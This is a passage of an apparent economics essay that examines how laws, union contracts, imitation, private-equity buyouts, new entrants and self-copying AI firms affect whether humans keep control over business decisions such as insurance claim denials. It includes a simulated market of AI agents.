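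This law protects authority over a decision, and it protects the jobs of reviewing doctors only as a consequence. Insurers can't escape it by outsourcing, because it also covers the companies they hire to review requests (California Department of Insurance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*, 2025). Employers could avoid it by paying their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law generally shields such plans from state insurance rules. They probably wouldn't switch for this reason alone, since review is a small part of what health cover costs.

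### A train crew rule and a port contract

Since June 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration has required most freight trains to have a crew of at least two. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (August 2026). According to the decision, an engineer controls nearly all of the train's movements, while a conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

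A train with only an engineer is still under human control. The rule adds a second crew member who can notice the engineer's mistakes, set a hand brake or help in a medical emergency, so it mainly protects a job and the safety check that comes with it. As far as the court could tell, the second crew member and the engineer don't have to be in the cab together. The rule would protect human control more directly if railroads wanted to run trains with nobody aboard.

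The two-person crew rule does not cover trucks, which compete with trains for freight. The railroads' trade association submitted a study to warn that automation could give trucking a labour-cost advantage. If trucks needed no driver and trains needed two people, some freight would move to trucks, and people could end up controlling less of the country's freight than if the law had allowed one-person trains. The court replied that the study assumed every train would need two people, whereas the rule allows exceptions. The shift would probably be slow anyway, because one extra wage adds little to the cost of running a freight train, which can be nearly three miles long.

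The contract between USMX, the employers' alliance for the East and Gulf Coast ports, and the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, protects jobs more openly. The union announced that its members had ratified it in February 2025 with nearly 99 per cent in favour (International Longshoremen's Association, 2025). It runs until 30 September 2030.

The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". A terminal where one person pressed a start button each morning might fall outside that definition, so the more specific clauses matter more. Employers may not unload ships with remotely operated cranes or use AI for clerical work. They may use remote cranes to stack containers in the yard, but need at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. According to the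 Journal of Commerce (2024), one dockworker can run several of these cranes at once, so this clause preserves more jobs than are needed to keep the cranes under human control.

Dockworkers gain authority over the decision to automate. A terminal can't introduce technology that changes their jobs until the union agrees or an arbitrator decides, and a terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day.

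Rival ports on the West Coast are exempt. Their contract provides for employers to introduce robotic terminals and forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices (Pacific Maritime Association, *Technology Automation Fact Sheet*, 2025). A container from Shanghai to Chicago can enter through either coast, so East Coast ports could lose some of that trade if automation made western ports cheaper. They would lose hardly any of the cargo going from Rotterdam to New York.

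The West Coast had three fully automated terminals by 2025 and the East Coast three partly automated ones, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States*. Together they are 7 per cent of American container terminals. Few terminals have automated even where the contract allows it, so the eastern ban may cost employers less than it seems.

### Review in name only

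A mandate stops insurers from competing by removing the human reviewer, but they can still compete by shortening each review. Suppose a ten-minute review costs an insurer 5 per policy. A rival whose reviewers take twenty seconds spends about 0.17 and still has a person approve every claim, so it keeps nearly all of the cost advantage the law was supposed to remove. California's law may encourage haste, because it gives health plans at most five business days for an ordinary decision and 72 hours for an urgent one, but sets no minimum time for the review.

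Some insurers' reviews have taken much less than twenty seconds. ProPublica, a news organization, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused payment on 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That totals 100 hours. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna said that the process covered only certain low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already had. At the time, many states, including California, required a doctor to make such decisions. The State Assembly's analysis of the 2024 bill cites California's older rule.

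Reviewers can also have enough time to check an algorithm's output but little power to depart from it. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was only a guide and was not used to decide coverage.

Override rates are harder to interpret. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. They may have approved results without checking them, but the rate may also have been low because the software made few mistakes. In the earlier example of software that gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, conscientious reviewers overturn only 1.6 per cent of its decisions. Planting known errors is a better test. Airports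 do this by occasionally showing baggage screeners a fake weapon on their X-ray machines.

People often fail such tests even when they have what they need to pass. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of around 55 per cent even though they could have checked the faulty automation against other information. A law guaranteeing ten minutes per claim would therefore not ensure real control.

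European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software and the knowledge to judge the case. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Enforcing a requirement for human review still depends on someone finding out how the review was done, and patients rarely start that process. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (2025) reports that California insurers denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, while patients nationwide appeal fewer than 0.2 per cent of denials. At those rates, 100,000 claims would lead to about 25,000 denials and fewer than 50 appeals. The California law lets regulators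 inspect insurers' software and procedures, so its effect probably depends more on those inspections than on complaints.

### How mandates end

Firms may gain little from the repeal of a law requiring human review if their competitors also pay for reviewers. If the law requiring a person to approve every household claim were repealed, each insurer's cost would fall to 95, competition would push the price from 103 to 98, and each would still earn 3 per policy. Customers, who seldom lobby, would get the saving.

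An insurer that expects to automate before the others could gain from repeal. With a million policies and a two-year lead, it could earn an extra 5 per policy each year until they caught up, or 10 million in all. Slower insurers might oppose repeal. Firms also gain from repeal if they have enough market power to keep part of the saving, or if exempt competitors are taking their customers. US railroads have some market power and lose some customers to exempt competitors, which helps explain why they have fought crew rules for a decade.

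The crew rule shows how quickly a mandate can be introduced and withdrawn. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, then withdrew it in 2019 while trying to override state crew laws. A court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency issued the present rule in 2024. A bill described in Progressive Railroading would repeal that rule. Another proposal would write the two-person requirement into statute, and a House committee approved it 54 to 11 in May 2026. President Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The rail union SMART-TD wants a statute because an agency can reverse its own regulation.

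Firms can also get legal requirements delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were late.

Mandates can also end because the person they require turns out to add nothing, or to add mistakes. Whether they do depends largely on who has to prove it. In 2019 the railroad agency dropped its proposal because accident data didn't establish that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it still had no such data, but it required large railroads to show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer". The court accepted this because disasters are rare and severe. A regulator that waited for statistical proof would have to wait for more accidents like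 the one in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, where a train with a one-person crew derailed in 2013 and killed 47 people.

A mandate without exceptions can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would justify ending it. The crew rule avoids this because railroads with special approval to run one-person trains must report every year on how those trains perform.

US rules once required a flight engineer on every airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the 1960s the regulator replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. Airlines then phased out the flight engineer, and the two pilots kept control of the aircraft. California's law has no comparable test for health plans, so even if software came to judge medical necessity better than doctors do, insurers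 would still need a doctor for every refusal until the legislature changed the law.

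## Whether AI makes practices spread and firms turn over faster

Where no law requires human review, its future depends on how fast cheaper methods spread. If market selection were as strong as is typical among US factories, a control cost of 5 per cent would take more than four centuries to reduce firms with human control from 90 to 10 per cent of a market. That estimate assumes that no firm changes its practice, and it is based on years when a growing firm had to hire people and win customers gradually. A practice can also spread when managers copy a rival, a buyer takes over a firm and reorganizes it, new firms start out with it, or a firm duplicates itself. AI could speed up all four, though probably not equally.

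### Profitable practices that nobody copied

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai that shows how slow imitation can be. Randomly chosen plants received free consulting on management practices already standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects, servicing looms before they break and tracking yarn. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

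The changes cost less than $3,000 per firm, apart from the consultants' time, yet the owners had not already made them. In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) report that the consultants recorded why each plant lacked any of 38 practices. In about 15 per cent of cases, the owner had never heard of the practice. The most common reason at the start, in slightly over 45 per cent of cases, was that the owner knew of the practice but wrongly thought it wouldn't be profitable. Many saw no need to record defects because their cloth was as good as their neighbours'. The consultants usually had to prove a method on a few looms before an owner would let them extend it to the rest.

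Competition had not removed these firms, which had been in business for 20 years on average. A 50 per cent tariff kept out Chinese cloth, and well-run firms could not expand because owners trusted only relatives with important decisions. The number of the leading director's brothers and sons predicted a firm's size much better than the quality of its management did. The best-managed firm had a single large plant, mainly because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another.

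In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found that seven years after the consulting ended, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. In a more detailed working paper, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) reported that between 2011 and 2017, firms that had received only a short diagnosis copied less than one of the 38 practices per plant from other firms, and none mentioned learning from the firms that had received the full consulting.

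The arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices dropped in the plants that had received the full consulting. Plants were especially likely to drop daily checks on defects and daily meetings about quality, which took up managers' attention. They kept recording defects and servicing machines, and they kept up daily checks on stopped looms, where neglect shows at once. A human audit team at an insurer is more like the quality meetings than the loom checks, because it takes up time every day and nobody notices for months if it does its work badly.

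Better information also led the owners to delegate more decisions. Once they had daily figures on stock, quality and output, a manager could no longer steal yarn unnoticed. A typical owner went from visiting the plant every day to three times a week and let the manager hire weavers. An insurer's directors might similarly hand more decisions to claims software once they get reliable daily reports on it. They would decide fewer cases but could still notice trouble and step in, as long as the reports don't depend on the software.

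### How imitation removes control without removing firms

Imitation can be added to the estimate of how long displacement takes. Suppose that each year a fraction r of the insurers with reviewers look at another insurer, chosen at random but with large ones more likely to attract notice, and copy it if it has no reviewers. Nobody copies in the other direction. The time for human control to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the market is then

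t = 4.39 / (k × c + r)

With selection strength k at 0.2 and control cost c at 0.05, selection contributes 0.01 to the sum in brackets.

| r | Years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent | Part of the fall due to imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 439 | none |
| 0.02 | 146 | two thirds |
| 0.1 | 40 | 91 per cent |
| 0.5 | 9 | 98 per cent |

In 2011 the Indian plants that had received only the diagnosis lacked about 60 per cent of the practices, and copying from other firms filled about 4 per cent of those gaps in six years. If neighbouring plants used a quarter of the practices, as the plants in the study had at first, the yearly copying rate r was roughly 0.02. Even copying this slow would do twice as much as selection to spread a 5 per cent saving, which fits the finding that most productivity growth in manufacturing has happened inside firms. If r is 0.5, human control nearly vanishes within a decade,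 though every insurer may still be in business.

Claims software probably has a higher r than loom maintenance. Insurers can easily see the saving in their accounts. A software supplier can take the same method to every insurer in a country and has a commercial reason to do so, whereas no weaver gained by teaching a rival. Managers can also ask an AI system how other insurers handle claims, and similar advice would have helped the Indian owners with practices they had never heard of.

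It would have helped less with mistaken beliefs. Those owners had heard of preventive maintenance but didn't believe in it, and some managers will be just as slow to believe in unsupervised software, whether or not they are right. Managers can also wrongly favor such software. If they think that reviewers cost 5 per policy when reviewers save 2, easier imitation spreads the mistake faster than losses can correct it.

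### What buyers did before AI

A takeover can bring in a practice that a firm's own managers would never have tried. The best-studied buyers are private equity funds, which buy companies, run them for some years and sell them. In *Do Private Equity Owned Firms Have Better Management Practices?*, Bloom, Sadun and van Reenen (2015) used a survey of more than 15,000 firms and found that companies owned by such funds were better managed than family, government and other privately owned firms, and about as well managed as listed ones. The fund-owned companies were strongest at monitoring. They may be better managed because funds choose well-run firms to buy.

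Buyouts Insider's *PE ownership leads to cleaner restaurants, study finds* reports on a study by Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen, who used ten years of health inspections of more than 50,000 Florida restaurants, about 3,500 of which belonged to chains owned by buyout funds. Bernstein and Sheen concluded that these owners change how individual restaurants work, which takes training and monitoring at every site. The new owners increased human supervision, presumably because it was profitable.

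*The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, compared about 3,600 American companies bought out between 1980 and 2011 with others of the same industry, size and age. Two years after the buyout, output per worker had risen by 7.6 percentage points more than at the comparison firms, though the margin of error included zero. For companies that were privately held before the buyout, the gain was 10.8 points, and this estimate was more certain.

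Jobs fell by 12 per cent after buyouts of listed companies but rose by 15 per cent after buyouts of private ones, partly because the new owners bought other businesses. More than 80 per cent of the average productivity gain came from higher revenue rather than a smaller workforce. Buyers of small private firms have therefore not usually focused on cutting jobs. The figures do not cover who could approve or stop a company's decisions.

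Two years is fast compared with the decades that selection needs, but buyouts reach few firms. Davis and colleagues counted about 9,800 in 34 years, or about 290 a year, in a country that now has about 5 million firms with employees. The companies they could trace that were bought out in an average year employed about 200,000 people, well under 1 per cent of private-sector jobs. At that rate, buyouts alone would not transform an industry within a lifetime, though the threat of one may make other managers act sooner.

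### Funds that buy firms in order to automate them

Since 2025 a group of investors has been buying service firms to rebuild them around AI, a strategy that venture capitalists call the AI roll-up. The venture firm General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion for its version (Loizos, 2025, *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*). Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms outright and puts its own AI engineers inside them, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). Beacon, which buys small software companies, was acquiring about one a week when it raised $225 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). Other targets include rental agencies and call centres (PYMNTS, 2026, *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI*).

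*AGI raises $70M to buy up and transform insurance firms into AI-native* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a company that has raised money to make roughly the same changes at real insurance firms that the cheaper insurer in the running example has made.

Such a purchase is financially attractive. Suppose the insurer with reviewers earns 3 per policy a year and a buyer offers 60 per policy, which the owner would need twenty years to earn by keeping the firm. The buyer dismisses the reviewers and earns 8 per policy, a return of 13 per cent a year. If the buyer spends all its profit on similar insurers at the same price, it grows by 13 per cent a year and goes from 1 per cent of the market to half in about 31 years. If investors add twice as much as it earns, it grows by 40 per cent a year and gets there in about 12 years.

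Buying a firm would avoid the main obstacle that kept efficient firms from growing in the French and Italian data, where higher profits hardly led to higher sales, because the buyer doesn't have to win customers from competitors. Human control can disappear from an industry this way while the insurer with human reviewers is still profitable and its customers are content.

This calculation could be wrong for several reasons. Owners who see what buyers do with their firms will ask for more than 60, and each purchase needs managers who can carry out the reorganization. Davis and colleagues found that when a private equity group rapidly increased its number of deals, jobs at the companies it bought grew more slowly, which is consistent with managers having too little time for each company. A buyer that takes on a company a week may meet the same limit, unless AI also does the reorganizing. And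 if the control cost is actually minus 2, the insurer the buyer bought for 60 will earn only 1 without its reviewers.

The funding figures measure investors' hopes rather than results, and they don't show how much human control the funds remove. Bloomberg Law's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026) describes Shield Technology Partners, which buys stakes in small IT companies and uses AI to resolve customers' support requests. If software resets a forgotten password without asking anyone, the company saves labour and gives up very little control. A firm would give up much more control by letting software sign off a client's accounts.

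### New firms that never had reviewers

The same funds offer indirect evidence on how easily new firms can enter a market. Loizos explains that General Catalyst sets up AI companies in particular fields, then uses them to buy established firms along with their customers. The new companies would have less reason to buy these firms if they could easily attract the customers with lower prices.

Before AI, even the young high-tech manufacturers that gained most from a cost advantage would have needed about two centuries to displace rivals whose costs were 5 per cent higher.

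AI could matter more by making firms cheaper to start. In Syverson's model of customer loyalty, the gap between the best possible cost and the highest cost at which a firm can survive is proportional to the cube root of the cost of entry. In the earlier example, the best possible insurer has a cost of 90 and firms survive at costs up to 102, so the insurer with reviewers survives at 100. If AI halves the cost of starting an insurer, the limit falls to 99.5 and the insurer with reviewers closes, even though no insurer's claims software has improved.

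But much of the cost of starting an insurer is the capital that backs its policies, and AI doesn't reduce that. If capital and licences were nine tenths of the cost of entry and AI eliminated the rest, the limit would fall only from 102 to 101.6. Human control is more exposed to newcomers in trades such as bookkeeping or translation, where a founder needs little besides skill and a computer.

Companies with no employees remain mostly an idea. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes a firm with an AI chief executive that coordinates specialized agents, and calls the subject "nascent and conceptual". Funding is a poor measure of how close such firms are to existing, because a company can raise billions before it gains a noticeable share of any market.

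### Copying a whole firm

The tacit, scattered knowledge that Nelson and Winter described makes it hard for a firm to reproduce even its own success, so a new branch is an imperfect copy of the original. This limits the growth of firms without human control as much as that of any other firm.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), argues that this limit would disappear if AI systems did all the work. He starts with a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. Because software can be copied, a firm with one outstanding team of AI engineers could run a thousand copies of it, each with the same tacit knowledge and habits of working together. The firm could also replace every middle manager with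 a copy of its chief executive, and combine what the copies learned.

The best-run of the Indian weaving firms stayed at one plant because its owner could not find a second person he trusted. If he could have copied a manager, he might have opened ten plants and driven his badly run neighbours out of business. But he needed someone trustworthy as much as someone talented, so a copied manager would have helped only if he could check what the first one did.

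If hiring no longer limited growth, money would limit it instead, as in the example built on Winter's model. The selection strength in that example is about 3, which is probably the most that copying could achieve without outside investors or takeovers. At that strength, selection would displace human control in 29 years if control cost 5 per cent.

Copying strengthens selection most when an insurer can duplicate its own software but rivals can't get it, because the insurer then keeps its advantage as it grows. If a supplier sells the same software to everyone, the advantage disappears within a year or two, and any loss of human control comes from imitation rather than selection. Patel expects the advantage to stay inside firms, since data and specialized models would be the only assets that competitors couldn't hire away.

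He also expects firms to become much larger, because copies of the same system would communicate almost without error. An audit team would cost less per policy in such a firm, but it would have far more to understand. Patel thinks the gap in knowledge between the AI systems that run a company and the shareholders who own it would widen enormously. Control might then be worth almost nothing, even though it would cost very little.

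Patel does not predict that one company would take over the economy, because internal plans go wrong without profits and losses to correct them. His argument is about AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he gave his description only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market in which copying was easy and failure was common. Twenty AI agents each answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds, typically finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

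In one version, a wrong answer cost 500, and over ten runs average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid 1 for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that wrote out their working spent too much and failed, while those with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" lasted longer but got most answers wrong. The agents received no information about the payment rule or their own results, so they were not deliberately giving up accuracy to save money.

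A third version replaced agents at random to measure the effect of rewording alone. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with so few runs the change could be due to chance. Part of the rise to 94 per cent may come from the model's tendency to add careful instructions when it rewrites a text. That tendency cannot explain the fall to 10 per cent, which was in the opposite direction.

Like human review, the agents' written working costs money and prevents mistakes. It spread when buyers paid for right answers, and nearly disappeared when they paid for cheap ones and nobody checked. For the same reason, human review in an insurance market could spread or disappear, depending on whether customers and courts find out about wrongly refused claims.

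It is less clear how quickly a real market would tip. In the market that charged for tokens, about 10 per cent of agents failed per round, close to the yearly closure rate of American factories in the 1980s. Yet in eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. Selection was this strong partly because costs differed so much. At the start, the average agent spent 309 per round to earn 100 and was bankrupt after about five rounds, whereas the insurer with reviewers has costs only 5 per cent above its rival's. Selection was also strong because every newcomer copied one of the best performers. Real founders often don't know which firms those are, let alone how they work.

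A toy market like this can prove that selection can remove a quality nobody pays for, even if nobody wants it removed. It has no people, prices or trade between agents, so it can't show how often this happens in real industries.

It may be a better model of what goes on inside a firm. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to separate competition between firms from selection among the people and AI agents within each firm. An insurer could run a thousand claims agents and replace the most expensive ones every night with copies of the cheapest. It would complete 25 rounds in less than a month, long before its market share changed, and its managers might not realize they had been selecting for carelessness.

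### What firms reported at the start of 2026

Most companies had seen nothing so dramatic by the beginning of 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. But more than 90 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said the same of sales per employee.

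They expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 per cent on average and reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. Even if a firm gained that 1.4 per cent and its rivals gained nothing, its yearly growth would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points at a selection strength of 0.2. Market selection could hardly have begun to act on differences that small. However, the figures cover a period that ended in January, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

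Younger firms used AI more often, as one would expect if it spreads partly through new firms entering the market. Larger and more productive firms also used it more often, so if firms that use AI grow faster, some of the difference will be due to strengths they had before they adopted it. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

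None of these numbers measures human control. The most common use was generating text, and a manager who drafts a letter with AI still decides whether to send it. The executives' own use of AI averaged an hour and a half a week. The 69 per cent would include both an insurer whose staff use AI only to summarize documents and one whose software pays every claim without a person seeing it. Measuring control would require asking firms which decisions take effect before a person has seen them, and who can reverse them.

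Firms that hand over decisions sometimes take them back. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated systems meant to replace veteran engineers. Quality was disappointing, and Ford rehired veterans, who trained the systems and taught younger staff. Ford has since returned to the top of an industry ranking of vehicle quality. It could correct its mistake because defects in cars show up fairly soon, while the people who know how to find them can still be rehired. If an insurer took ten years to discover a similar mistake, its old reviewers might have retired.
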